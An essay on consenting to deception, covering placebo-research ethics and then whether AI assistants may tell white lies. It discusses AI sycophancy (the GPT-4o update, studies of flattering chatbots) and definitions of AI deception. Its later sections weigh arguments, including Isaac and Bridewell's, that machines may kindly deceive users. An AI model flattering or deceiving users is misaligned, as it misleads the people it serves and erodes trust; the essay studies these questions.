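Dr. Amin should also tell him afterward what she lied about, so that he can complain or refuse next time, as Priya can after her party. A general warning may not be enough. Lan and colleagues report that in their earlier research, telling people whether a performer was a magician or a psychic had little effect until the researchers also explained how the trick worked. But later disclosure can't be strictly necessary for valid consent. If Walter died the night before Dr. Amin was due to tell him, his permission would still be valid, just as a patient who dies during an operation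 still consented to it. When he agrees, he needs a genuine commitment that she will tell him, and perhaps a written record that his daughter could read if he died first.

With all these terms in place, Walter's consent to being lied to would be about as good as anyone's could be. But the lie probably wouldn't deceive him, because the agreement concerns one question, he made it recently, and he will remember it when Dr. Amin tells him that the scan looks good. He might still enjoy the wedding more for not knowing, but he wouldn't believe that he was well.

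Tom could insist on the same terms and still believe the hoax. He could rule out anything involving his family or his savings, set a limit of one year, keep the telephone number in his wallet and require the company to explain everything at the end. He still wouldn't know which parking fine was fake. His consent can be valid without spoiling the deception because the hoax could come on any of several hundred days and he doesn't much mind which. Walter, however, is waiting for the answer to one question, and it matters to him more than anything else Dr. Amin could tell him.

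## What do placebo studies show about deception with permission?

Korsgaard suspected that people who agree to be lied to will be on their guard, so the lies will stop working. Placebo researchers have a practical reason to find out whether she was right, because many of their experiments depend on volunteers believing something false.

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill or an injection of salt water. People who receive one often report less pain or other improvements, which is called the placebo effect. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) lists patients' expectations among its main likely causes. To test this, researchers need to change what people expect while keeping the treatment the same, and the simplest way is to lie to them about what they are getting.

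In one experiment that Miller and colleagues discuss, researchers caused pain in 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome by inflating a balloon in the rectum. They told the women they were testing four drugs, some that reduced this kind of pain and some that increased it. In fact, they used one drug, lidocaine, in two forms, along with two placebos. The women's regular doctor at the clinic carried out the procedure.

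In this report's terms, ordinary drug trials involve concealment rather than lies of this kind. Volunteers know that they will get either the drug or a placebo, but neither they nor the researchers know which.

Placebo researchers also can't defend their lies as kindness. Miller and colleagues point out that everyday deceptions are usually meant to benefit the person deceived, whereas the researchers' deceptions benefit science. When Daniel lied to get Priya to her party, it was doubtful whether he was using her at all. The researchers are plainly using their volunteers, so they can't answer the charge of treating them merely as a means by denying that they use them.

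### The balanced placebo design

The balanced placebo design separates a drug's effect from the effect of people's expectations. Researchers divide volunteers into four groups, or arms, and independently vary what they say about the pill and what is in it. Suppose they test a painkiller on 200 people, 50 in each arm, and measure how far pain falls on a ten-point scale. The figures in the last column are invented.

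| What the researchers say | What the volunteers get | Deceived? | Average fall in pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is the painkiller" | Painkiller | No | 5 |
| "This is the painkiller" | Placebo | Yes | 3 |
| "This is a placebo" | Painkiller | Yes | 2 |
| "This is a placebo" | Placebo | No | 1 |

In this example, the painkiller reduces pain by two extra points when people expect it (5 minus 3), but only one when they don't (2 minus 1). Expecting a painkiller reduces pain by two points by itself (3 minus 1), and by three when people also receive the drug (5 minus 2). So the drug and the expectation strengthen each other. An ordinary trial couldn't show this, because everyone in it is equally unsure what they are taking.

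Researchers have used the design with healthy volunteers to study alcohol, caffeine, nicotine and other substances. In 2005, Miller and colleagues knew of no trial that had used it with patients, and they thought unease about deceiving patients was the likely reason. The third arm may be the more worrying of the two deceptive arms, since someone who has taken the drug but thinks it was a sugar pill may assume it is safe to drive home.

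### Asking for permission

Miller and colleagues propose that researchers tell people, before they decide whether to take part, that the study involves deception. They call this authorised deception. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in medical and behavioral research*, had already recommended such a warning under the name "second order consent".

In the consent form that Miller and colleagues suggest, the researchers admit they "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study" and say they can't get valid results otherwise. They add that an independent ethics committee has found the form's account of the major risks and benefits accurate. They also promise to explain the deception at the end.

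This provides much of what Walter's agreement with Dr. Amin lacked. The deception has an end date, the researchers promise to reveal it, they may not lie about serious risks, and volunteers can leave the experiment.

When asking for consent, researchers sometimes describe deception in milder words. In a study of dexamfetamine that used the balanced placebo design, the consent form warned that some information "may be inaccurate". Miller and colleagues call this an understatement at best, since the researchers lied to participants in two of the four arms. *Mental Training for Better Achievement* (2018) describes a study in which researchers warned people at the University of Tübingen that they might be "incompletely informed". The researchers then told some of those who received the real training that they were in the control group, and told some of the control group that their training was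 effective. A person might agree to incomplete information and still object to being told something false.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits researchers to deceive participants without warning them if the study is valuable enough and no honest method would work, provided that the researchers explain the deception afterward and let participants withdraw their data. The code also forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause physical pain, which, read literally, would rule out many experiments on placebo pain relief.

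Miller and colleagues don't think an explanation afterward is enough, because some people would never have joined a study if they had known it involved deception. They compare the explanation to compensating an injured person, whose rights were still violated. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, agrees that a person cannot consent to a deception that is already over. Chwang would presumably disagree, because he thinks later approval can count as consent, but his view would help researchers only with the volunteers who turned out not to mind.

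### Does a warning spoil the deception?

Miller and colleagues describe two early experiments on this question. In the 1970s, Holmes and Bennett told psychology students to expect between two and eight painful electric shocks, which never came. They had told some students beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception, but those students were just as anxious as the others, and their pulse and breathing were no different.

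Wiener and Erker later tested a more specific warning, telling half of 68 students that they might be "purposefully misinformed". All the students then read transcripts from a rape trial and heard either the true verdict or a false one. The warning made no detectable difference to how they assigned responsibility. But psychology students often know that experimenters lie, so the unwarned students may have been suspicious too.

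Martin and Katz, in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process* (2010), tested the wording that Miller and colleagues had proposed for a warning about deception. They recruited 40 adults, mostly students, at York University in Canada and paid them $20 each. They told all 40 that the study was about a new anesthetic cream called Alevocaine. The cream was really an ordinary moisturizer. Twenty of the participants also read the warning in their consent form and heard the experimenter repeat it.

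The experiment took place in a room set up like a doctor's office. The researchers applied heat to each volunteer's forearm to find the temperatures that person rated as 3 and as 6 on a pain scale from 0 to 10. They then put the same moisturizer on two patches of skin, calling it "Alevocaine" on one and "control cream" on the other. For several rounds they secretly used the milder heat on the Alevocaine patch, so that the Alevocaine seemed to work. Finally, they applied the stronger heat to both patches and compared the ratings.

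The unwarned volunteers rated the pain 1.40 points lower on the Alevocaine patch, and the warned volunteers rated it 1.05 points lower. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.57).

This doesn't show that the warning had no effect. With only 20 people in each group, the margin of error on the 0.35-point difference is about 1.2 points either way, so the warning could have weakened the placebo effect by more than a point, or even strengthened it somewhat. The experiment gives better evidence that the warning didn't abolish the placebo effect, because the warned volunteers still showed a clear one.

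But less pain doesn't prove that the volunteers were deceived. Placebos can also work through conditioning, in which the body learns to respond to a pill or cream because relief has followed it before. Alfano says in *Placebos Effects and Informed Consent* that conditioning works even on people who know it is happening. So a volunteer who had seen through the story about Alevocaine might still have felt less pain after several rounds of milder heat.

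The volunteers' comments about the cream are more direct evidence of deception. Nine of the 20 warned volunteers and seven of the 20 unwarned ones had wondered whether Alevocaine was a real drug. So 11 people read that the researchers had misdescribed something, took part anyway, and apparently never suspected the main lie. Lack of curiosity doesn't explain this, since 17 of the 20 warned volunteers had wondered what the misdescribed part was. They may have believed in the cream because they had felt it work. A warning might protect people more when they have only someone's word to go on.

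These 11 people count against Korsgaard's suggestion that an open-ended agreement puts a person on guard about everything. They are in Tom's position rather than Walter's, because they didn't know which statement was false.

### Would people still take part?

Nobody in either of Martin and Katz's groups refused to join after reading the consent form or withdrew their data afterward. This is weak evidence about how a warning affects recruitment, because the volunteers had already passed a telephone screening and come to the laboratory. People who read the same warning on a poster might not have called. Miller and colleagues cite one clinical study in which a warning had no substantial effect on enrollment, but those patients had agreed to let researchers conceal details rather than deceive them.

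Most of the 20 warned volunteers said they had felt curious, while six reported some anxiety and one reported anger. When asked at the end, each group tended to prefer the procedure it had been given. Thirteen of the warned volunteers clearly preferred having had the warning, and several said they would have felt angry or cheated without it. Only three of the unwarned volunteers wished they had been warned. Ten of the others thought a warning would have made them suspicious and spoiled the results.

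People who had been deceived without permission said they were less bothered than the warned volunteers expected to be in their place. Martin and Katz suggest that the deceived participants may have played down their feelings to save face, because they were answering the experimenter who had just lied to them.

Patients may feel differently, because they depend on doctors in a way that students don't depend on experimenters. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* (2007) reports interviews with potential participants, including doctors. Only one interviewee, a psychiatrist, thought deception in research was wrong in itself, but the interviewees didn't agree on which kinds were acceptable.

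At least one research team has since used authorised deception with psychiatric patients. In *Placebo response mitigation with a participant-focused psychoeducational procedure* (2020), researchers told people with depression or psychotic disorders that they had an even chance of receiving an experimental antidepressant, but gave all of them a placebo for two weeks. The researchers stated in the consent form that the study involved some deception, and they explained everything at the end. Because every patient received the same warning, the study can't show what difference it made. More can be at stake in such a study than in a test of hand cream, because a depressed patient may have joined in the hope of getting the drug.

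### Is the permission valid consent?

Without authorised deception, researchers may claim fuller consent than they have. Miller and Kaptchuk, in *Deception of Subjects in Neuroscience* (2008), describe a study in which 20 people tasted wine in a brain scanner. The researchers presented what they said were five wines, priced from $5 to $90. There were only three, and two appeared twice, once at a high price and once at a low one. In their article, the researchers reported that the tasters had been informed about the experiment and had consented. They never told the tasters the truth, for fear of spoiling their small pool of future volunteers.

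Miller and Kaptchuk admit that even authorised deception "falls short of full informed consent", but they think it gives people a fair chance to decide whether to join. Clarke, in *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, also considers deception incompatible with informed consent, but he argues that some participants can choose rationally and autonomously to take part by consenting indirectly.

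The American regulations that Miller and Kaptchuk quote allow ethics committees to waive parts of informed consent only if the research carries no more than minimal risk and meets other conditions. If deception always made consent invalid, a deceptive study with greater risks could never go ahead, even if it was valuable and volunteers agreed to take part after being warned about the deception.

Deceived volunteers lack information, but whether that invalidates their consent depends on how important the information is. Martin and Katz's volunteers knew that the heat would hurt and that they could stop. They didn't know that the cream was moisturizer, but this deception didn't make the experiment more dangerous. If the researchers had lied about how hot the device could get, the volunteers would have known too little about what they were risking.

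A lie can also manipulate people into joining a study. This is a serious objection to Martin and Katz's procedure, because they told the lie about Alevocaine while asking for consent. Someone might have put up with the pain to help develop a new anesthetic. She knew from the warning that something was misdescribed, but she couldn't have known that it was her reason for taking part. Researchers could reduce this problem by lying only about details that come up after people have joined, though this isn't always possible when they need to hide the study's purpose.

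Um rejects the defense that no reasonable person would care about a small lie. Suppose a volunteer hates pink and would have refused to enter a laboratory with pink walls. A researcher who didn't think to mention the walls has not been dishonest. But if he deliberately deceives her about something because most people wouldn't mind, he can't excuse himself by calling her unreasonable, since the decision to take part was hers. An advance warning at least lets people with strong feelings about deception stay away.

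Um thinks people have a right not to be deceived but can waive it for a particular subject, as poker players do for the cards they hold. He therefore considers authorised deception promising but too "global", because volunteers agree to be deceived in general rather than about a particular subject.

He suggests two ways to make people's consent more specific. Researchers could tell them that a pill "may be *either* active medication *or* a sugar pill". Or they could name the subject of the deception, for example by saying that they may deceive people only about how effective the pills are.

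Both suggestions improve consent, but they can defeat the purpose of a balanced placebo design. If researchers say that a pill may be either the drug or a placebo, they are running an ordinary blind trial, and participants don't form the firm expectation that the researchers want to study. Telling participants what the deception is about might have a similar effect. In the example with 200 people, researchers tell 100 "This is the painkiller" and the other 100 "This is a placebo", but give the painkiller to 50 people in each group. Anyone who knew the design should therefore think they had an even chance of getting the drug, whatever the researchers said.

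As with Walter, the more precisely people know what deception they are agreeing to, the less likely they are to believe it. This is less of a problem for researchers than for Dr. Amin, because they can name a fairly broad subject and still leave volunteers unsure what the deception is. They could also mislead a smaller share of volunteers, though they would then need to recruit more.

These reasons count against studies that hide serious risks, and against many in which the volunteers had no warning. None of the reasons rules out valid consent in every deceptive study.

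### Placebos without deception

Researchers have also tried telling people they are taking a placebo. In 2010, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues published a trial of these open-label placebos with 80 patients who had irritable bowel syndrome. They told the patients who got the pills that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body responds to placebos automatically, that a positive attitude isn't necessary, and that taking the pills regularly is important. Many later researchers have used the same explanation.

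*Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 randomized trials with 4,648 participants. On average, the placebo groups improved by 0.35 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's scores vary) more than the comparison groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person on an open-label placebo did better than about 64 percent of those without one.

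| Trials or outcomes compared | Average benefit (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with a diagnosed condition | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Generally healthy people | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| What people reported themselves | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Objective measures | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

The main reason for caution is the gap between what people reported and what researchers measured objectively. People in these trials know whether they received the treatment, so those who got pills and an encouraging explanation may feel obliged to report an improvement, and those who got nothing may be disappointed. Researchers can't solve this by blinding people, because an open-label placebo by definition involves telling them that they are taking a placebo.

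Fendel and colleagues relaxed the usual standards for judging bias because every trial would otherwise have received the worst rating. They argue that the effect of knowing which group you are in can't be separated from the placebo effect. That may be true, but it also makes it hard to tell whether participants felt better or only said they did. Most of the trials were also short, with a median length of one week.

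The average benefit was 0.29 in the 41 comparisons against no treatment, 0.41 against a waiting list and 0.50 against usual care. It was also 0.50 in seven comparisons where the other group got the same inert treatment with an explanation that drew attention away from any benefit, such as a technical reason for using a nasal spray. This suggests that the encouraging explanation matters, not just the inert treatment. The differences between the four kinds of comparison could be due to chance.

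Open-label placebos weaken the argument that doctors need to deceive patients to give them the benefits of a placebo. But the evidence is incomplete. Fendel and colleagues left out comparisons with deceptive placebos, so their results don't show how much benefit, if any, a doctor gives up by being honest. Open-label placebos don't refute the claim that nobody can consent to being deceived. A patient who knows she is taking a sugar pill can agree to it as she would to any other treatment, because nobody has deceived her.

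The encouraging explanation can be misleading. A doctor who tells a patient that the placebo effect is powerful should probably add that the average benefit is small and that researchers have not shown an overall effect on objective measures. The placebo might then work less well. Trials without an encouraging explanation found an average benefit of only 0.11, but there were just eight of them, and the difference from the other trials was not statistically significant.

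### Undisclosed placebos in ordinary care

A doctor who gives a patient a sugar pill and calls it a painkiller is not doing research and usually has no permission to deceive. Martin and Katz quote a position statement in which the American Pain Society says that deceiving patients about treatments violates their right to consent to or refuse them. Miller and colleagues allow some deception in research that they would consider fraudulent in medical care. They think researchers should not do what the gastroenterologist did and deceive their own patients.

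The case for undisclosed placebos is that they may help people at little risk. The philosopher Bennett Foddy, whom Alfano discusses, argues that doctors should prescribe a deceptive placebo when it is the most effective treatment available and has no risks. Another philosopher, Jonathan Pugh, argues that deception undermines autonomy only through its usual effects, which are to subject the patient's will to the doctor's or to stop the patient from pursuing his own aims effectively. Pugh thinks a deceptive placebo often has neither effect.

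But even a harmless pill can interfere with a patient's aims. Someone who thinks he is taking a strong muscle relaxant may stop driving, turn down a drink at his daughter's wedding, or put off seeing a physiotherapist. And if an honest placebo would work about as well, the deceptive one doesn't meet Foddy's condition that it be the best treatment available.

Patients also seem to resent hidden placebos, even ones that work. In *Placebo acceptability in chronic pain patients* (2018), patients rated from 0 to 10 how deceived they would feel and how much trust they would lose. For a hidden placebo that improved their condition, the median ratings were 5 for deception and 6 for lost trust. If their condition stayed the same, both ratings rose to 9. For an open placebo that helped, the medians were 3 for deception and 2 for lost trust. Some patients may have rated even an open placebo as deceptive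 because they felt that a doctor who hands over a sugar pill is still pretending to treat them.

Alfano adds that telling patients everything raises a difficulty, because information can change what a treatment does. In one study of finasteride, a drug that Alfano's imaginary patient wants for baldness, 30.9 percent of men who had been told that erectile dysfunction was an uncommon side effect reported it, compared with 9.6 percent of men who had not been told about the risk. The informed men also reported reduced libido more often (23.6 percent versus 7.7 percent).

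This makes it hard to state the risk accurately. If a doctor tells a patient that about one man in ten has this problem, that figure comes from men who weren't told about it, so it may not apply to him once he has heard it. If she says nothing, he has not agreed to a risk he might care about a great deal.

Alfano suggests that the doctor could explain the problem and ask the patient's permission not to name the side effects until the treatment is over. This authorised concealment has its own dangers. The patient might imagine something worse, or mistake the signs of a stroke for one of the undisclosed side effects. Alfano would therefore give him a list in a sealed envelope, to open if anything unexpected happens. The patient could also choose a friend who is told the side effects and can step in, much as Walter's daughter might.

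Alfano thinks doctors might also ask permission to deceive patients outright, with the same safeguards. So far this is only a proposal. The experiments with students provide little evidence about whether it would work, because a patient with one illness and one prescription would know roughly what the lie was about.

A doctor can more easily avoid deceiving a patient about placebos when the treatment involves many pills. Alfano cites research by Ader on psoriasis, in which patients began with full-strength medicine and then moved gradually to inert pills that looked and tasted the same. They did as well as patients on normal treatment. A doctor could tell a patient at the start that some of the later pills would be inert, without saying which. The patient would not know whether each pill was real, but would have no false belief about any of them.

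## May an AI system tell white lies?

Nora has written a poem for her father's funeral on Thursday. She shows it to a general-purpose AI assistant and asks whether it is good. Most of it isn't. The rhymes are forced, and the second verse is generic. But two lines describe how her father scraped the ice off her car before she woke up, and anyone who knew him would recognize him in them.

The assistant could tell her a white lie, such as "It's beautiful, and I wouldn't change a word." It could praise the lines about the ice and say nothing about the rest. Or it could refuse to judge, perhaps by telling her that only she can know whether the poem is right for her father.

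Suppose the assistant would rank the poem near the bottom and list its faults if shown it as an anonymous competition entry. Then it has an assessment in the sense that matters to Nora, and "I wouldn't change a word" misrepresents that assessment. This answers the objection that the praise can't be a lie because poems are a matter of taste and a language model has none.

Selective praise is harder to classify. If Nora asks whether the poem is good and hears only praise, she will probably conclude that it is. An assistant that chose its praise to produce that conclusion would deceive her with true remarks, as Ruth deceived Priya. If it instead tells her that the lines about the ice are by far the best part, she can draw her own conclusion about the rest, or ask about it.

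She may also be asking whether the poem is suitable for a funeral, and it may be, since a daughter's clumsy poem can suit the occasion better than a stranger's polished one. An assistant doesn't need to lie if it answers this question truthfully and makes clear which question it is answering.

Refusing to judge a poem doesn't by itself cause a false belief, but it may still reveal the assistant's opinion. If the assistant praises good poems and declines to judge weak ones, Nora can work out that it thinks hers is weak. Refusing to judge anyone's poems would avoid this, but it would make the assistant useless to people who wanted help with them.

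### Definitions that leave out kind lies

Researchers who study AI deception often define it in ways that exclude the white lie to Nora. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) defines an AI lie roughly as a false statement strongly optimized for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure to make it true. "It's beautiful" is optimized for Nora's comfort, so it isn't a lie by this definition. But the paper proposes holding AI systems to a wider standard that also covers negligent falsehoods, whoever benefits from them.

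A later survey also requires a benefit to the deceiver. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, describe systems that induce false beliefs to secure "self-beneficial outcomes". On their formal definition, a signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The receiver forms a belief that doesn't match the sender's own.
- The receiver acts reasonably on that belief.
- The action brings the sender an actual or potential gain.

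The definition doesn't mention intention, which lets researchers apply it without settling whether a language model can intend anything.

If Nora believes the praise and reads the poem out unchanged, the lie meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on how the assistant came to tell it. Suppose its developers trained it on users' ratings, and mourners give high ratings to praise. If we count a high rating as a gain, the lie meets the third condition too. Another assistant might use the same words because its developers had told it to comfort the bereaved. If that assistant gained nothing, it would not have deceived Nora under these conditions, although she would be just as wrong about her poem.

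Leaving out kind lies can cause tests to miss them. *AI Deception* separates deception from hallucination, in which a system produces false or unfaithful content because its abilities fall short. The lie to Nora may be neither, because the assistant can tell that the poem is weak and may gain nothing by hiding it. Researchers who tested only for self-serving deception and factual mistakes could find no problem with an assistant that lied to every mourner. They would also miss an AI doctor that told Dr. Amin's lie to Walter, which is far more serious than praise for a poem.

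The narrow definitions suit researchers who are worried about AI systems that mislead their overseers to get something. A detector that flagged every compliment would be of little use to them. But they could still count flattery as deception and treat misleading overseers as much worse. An earlier survey by Park and colleagues defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Nora's comfort is such an outcome, so an assistant that routinely flattered mourners would be deceiving them.

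### What developers tell their assistants

The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It addresses white lies that many people think are fine, such as saying you love a gift you dislike: "Claude should not even tell white lies of this kind." The document does not absolutely prohibit lying, but Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like an absolute rule.

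Anthropic gives several reasons for AI systems to be honest. As these systems become more capable and influential, people need to trust what the systems say about the world and about themselves. Anthropic also wants AI to help people debate and reason for themselves. And it thinks being honest with others is connected to not deceiving oneself, since both involve keeping track of the truth.

It still leaves plenty of room for tact. In one of its examples, someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, and the owner asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude might reply that things are clearer in hindsight, and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared. This answer is gentle and truthful, and an owner who thinks about it will realize that they probably could have done something. In another example, a patient wants to discuss a diagnosis without hearing how likely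 a treatment is to work, and Anthropic suggests gently finding out what the patient wants to know. Dr. Amin could have done the same with Walter before the scan.

Claude may also keep its opinions to itself, but it may not give deliberately vague answers to placate people. Anthropic calls such vagueness epistemic cowardice and wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". So telling Nora that all poetry is subjective would probably break the rules, while openly declining to rate a funeral poem might not.

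The document defines deception partly by consent, as trying to create false beliefs that people "haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". Read literally, this definition would excuse Daniel's lie, since Priya would have agreed to it if she had understood it. It might also excuse a white lie to Nora, if she would rather hear that her poem is lovely. Anthropic rules out such lies by Claude with a separate requirement that it sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. Anthropic's definition of deception is therefore close to Parfit's thinking, but its rule about white lies is closer to Korsgaard's.

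OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models that by default they should not mislead people, either by making untrue statements or by "lying by omission", which means deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. This rule is stricter about omissions than Anthropic's. An assistant that praised the lines about the ice and said nothing about the rest might break OpenAI's rule if knowing the poem's faults would change Nora's view of it.

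Explicit instructions or the need to protect certain secrets, such as how to make a chemical weapon, can override the rule. To protect a secret, OpenAI prefers that a model refuse to answer rather than lie by omission, and lie by omission rather than lie outright. This ranking would be odd in Nora's case, because refusing to judge her poem could easily hurt her more than praising its best lines. OpenAI does not list kindness as a reason to override the rule, and it warns models against "unrealistic reassurances" in conversations about mental health.

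OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five core values, including honesty and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social norms. That could conflict with honesty in Nora's case, since the norm in many families is to say the poem was lovely.

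Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the revised document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and notes that the five values often conflict. He also quotes a passage on human agency that resembles Korsgaard's view. According to the passage, a model may help people reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what a user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". So even if an assistant were sure that Nora would prefer the lie, it would not have her permission to tell it.

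### Should an assistant be stricter than a friend?

Nora's best friend might tell her that the poem was beautiful, and few people would blame him. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard, partly because Claude talks to so many people. The company says Claude is in an "unusually repeated game", in which a lie that looks harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

The number of white lies an AI system tells doesn't make them wrong if each one is worth telling. Suppose two in every hundred people who hear false praise do something they later regret, such as paying to have a poem printed. A friend who tells fifty such lies in his life will cause about one regret, and an assistant that tells ten million will cause about 200,000. But the assistant may also have comforted the other 9.8 million people.

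A better argument is that a policy of white lies makes praise less informative. If the assistant praises every poem, its praise is like Dr. Amin's reassurances to Walter. Users who know the policy learn nothing from the praise, and users who don't may be misled. Nora can get around a flattering friend by asking a blunter one, but that is harder if the blunter friend now asks the same assistant what to think.

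Scale also affects who decides. A developer that sets a policy on white lies decides what millions of strangers can bear to hear, a judgment that a friend makes for one person. If the developer allowed white lies because most users would prefer them, it would also deceive the users who wanted the truth, just as a doctor would if she lied to all her patients for the same reason.

An assistant may know very little about the person it is talking to. Nora's friend knows whether she writes poems often, whether her brother has already winced at this one, and whether she plans to send it to a magazine, but the assistant may have only the poem and a question. This argument is getting weaker as assistants learn more about their users. Mowshowitz says the revised Model Spec includes several new pages on using context and a user's history. An assistant that has read a year of Nora's messages might know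 more about her state of mind than most of her friends do.

An assistant that knows nothing about Nora can still ask her, "Do you want help with it, or is it finished?" She can answer in a second, and she may find it easier to be frank with a machine than with a friend who has offered to help. So not knowing her is a reason for the assistant to ask what she wants, but not necessarily a reason to be blunt.

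### Who benefits from flattery?

Daniel had little to gain from deceiving Priya, but a company whose assistant tells Nora that her poem is beautiful may gain a returning customer. This makes it harder to call the policy benevolent, even if many of the lies do people some good.

Flattery can also appear without anyone deciding on it. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered people too readily. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, quotes OpenAI as saying that such behavior is "something the Model Spec explicitly discourages". OpenAI linked the problem partly to changes meant to make better use of user feedback. If people reward pleasant answers, training on their reactions can produce white lies that no employee would have approved. Anthropic similarly warns on the web page for *Claude's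 Constitution* that Claude's behavior may not always match the document.

In the best-known experiments on flattering assistants, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots available in mid-2025 affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*). This figure is relative, so if humans had approved of 40 actions in every 100, the chatbots would have approved of about 60.

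Cheng and colleagues also asked participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Afterward, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to think they had been in the right and less likely to think they should apologize. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic chatbots more and were more willing to use them again. A company that simply followed its users' preferences would therefore tend to make its assistant more flattering.

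These results concern quarrels, in which a false belief can hurt someone outside the conversation. If Nora wrongly blames her brother for their argument about the funeral, she may not speak to him for a year, which is worse than the congregation hearing a weak poem because she overrates it. The participants also answered right after the conversation, and someone who says then that he has nothing to apologize for may feel differently the next morning. So the experiments are good evidence against validating people's side of a dispute, but weaker evidence against small, kind lies.

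In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin objects that the study doesn't show that using a sycophantic chatbot is worse than what people would otherwise have done. The humans in the 49 percent comparison were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. In one experiment, the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people with a grievance would talk to a spouse or a friend, who might take their side even more readily than a sycophantic chatbot.

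He gives the example of a loneliness experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities did not reduce it. Nobody in the experiment spent the time with friends or family, which might have helped more.

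Tappin is right about what such studies can measure. A flattering assistant leaves Nora no worse informed if she would otherwise have shown the poem to an aunt who praises everything, but she misses some useful advice if she would have asked a retired English teacher. Tappin adds that these alternatives may change too, because the friend Nora would have called may be talking to a chatbot instead.

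But his objection concerns harm, and Nora could have a complaint even if the lie left her no worse off. Even if Dr. Amin could show that Walter's previous doctor would have told him the same lie, she would not have permission to tell it.

Legal limits also depend mainly on harm. As Tappin describes it, the European Union's AI Act prohibits deceptive techniques that lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act doesn't specify what situation those decisions should be compared with. A white lie about a poem would hardly ever meet this harm requirement, so whether assistants tell such lies is mostly up to developers.

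### Does politeness cover machines?

When a host unwraps an ugly vase and says "How lovely," the guest who gave it may have no grounds for complaint. Both know that people say this about presents, and the guest has arguably accepted the custom by taking part in it. Nora may have accepted something similar when she showed someone a poem about her dead father.

Some polite phrases are clearly as acceptable from machines as from people. If the assistant begins an email for Nora with "Dear Mr. Hughes," nobody will think that Mr. Hughes is dear to her. Readers on Mowshowitz's blog discussed a rule that would forbid AI systems to say false things but exempt "statements generally understood to be pleasantries". The exemption makes sense because people generally don't take such phrases literally, just as they don't with "Madam is not at home."

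Praise for the poem is different, because it comforts Nora only if she takes it at least partly seriously. Among people, customs about praise depend on shared knowledge. Nora knows that her aunt likes everything and that her friend is gentle with her when she is upset, so she can discount their praise. She has no comparable experience for judging an assistant's praise, and its reliability may change with the next update. Many people also ask a machine because they think it has no reason to be polite.

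If everyone came to expect assistants to praise funeral poems, the praise would no longer deceive anyone, but it would also be worth much less. A friend's polite praise still has value when Nora knows it is insincere, because he took the trouble to be kind to her in particular. It is hard to see what value a machine's praise would have once she knew that it gave everyone the same praise.

The 2025 Model Spec is ambiguous on this point. OpenAI says that the rule against lying "cannot be overridden implicitly", which seems to rule out consent based on custom. But it also says of made-up statistics for a satirical article, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". We can reconcile the two statements by distinguishing formalities from verdicts. Users don't reasonably expect "Dear Mr. Hughes" to be literally true, but Nora does reasonably expect the truth when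 she asks whether her poem is good.

### The case for letting machines be kind

The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell argue in *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017) that social robots must be able to detect deception, or malicious people will manipulate them. They say robots must also be able to deceive, because much of what people say to one another is technically deceptive but helps them get along, and a robot that couldn't take part would never fit in.

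Their ethical argument is about what they call an *ulterior motive*, a goal that takes priority over the ordinary norms of conversation, such as telling the truth. A fraudster and a comforting friend both have one, but they differ in what they are trying to achieve. Isaac and Bridewell conclude that we should judge a robot by such goals, not by whether each sentence is true. On this view, an assistant that tells Nora her poem is beautiful to help her through Thursday need not be doing anything wrong.

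Their view explains why the lie to Nora is much less bad than fraud. But a good motive doesn't settle whether the liar was entitled to decide, as Dr. Amin's case showed. A commercial assistant's motive can also be hard to identify, because the same sentence may comfort Nora and keep her subscribed. Fitting in doesn't always require lies, either. A tactful person can get through most funerals without saying anything false, and language models are good at finding tactful wording.

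Still, the prohibition has a drawback. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz follows a strict code himself, with exceptions for things like harmless jokes that he clears up within minutes, but he accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely. Levine's participants were also more accepting of lies told to fragile people about things those people couldn't change. Both groups may have noticed something that a strict rule doesn't account for.

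The case for a lie is strongest when the person can no longer use the truth. Suppose Nora is in the front pew, two minutes before she has to read her poem aloud, and types, "It's good, isn't it?" She has no time to rewrite it, and if the assistant declines to judge it, she will guess that the poem is bad. A friend sitting beside her should probably say yes.

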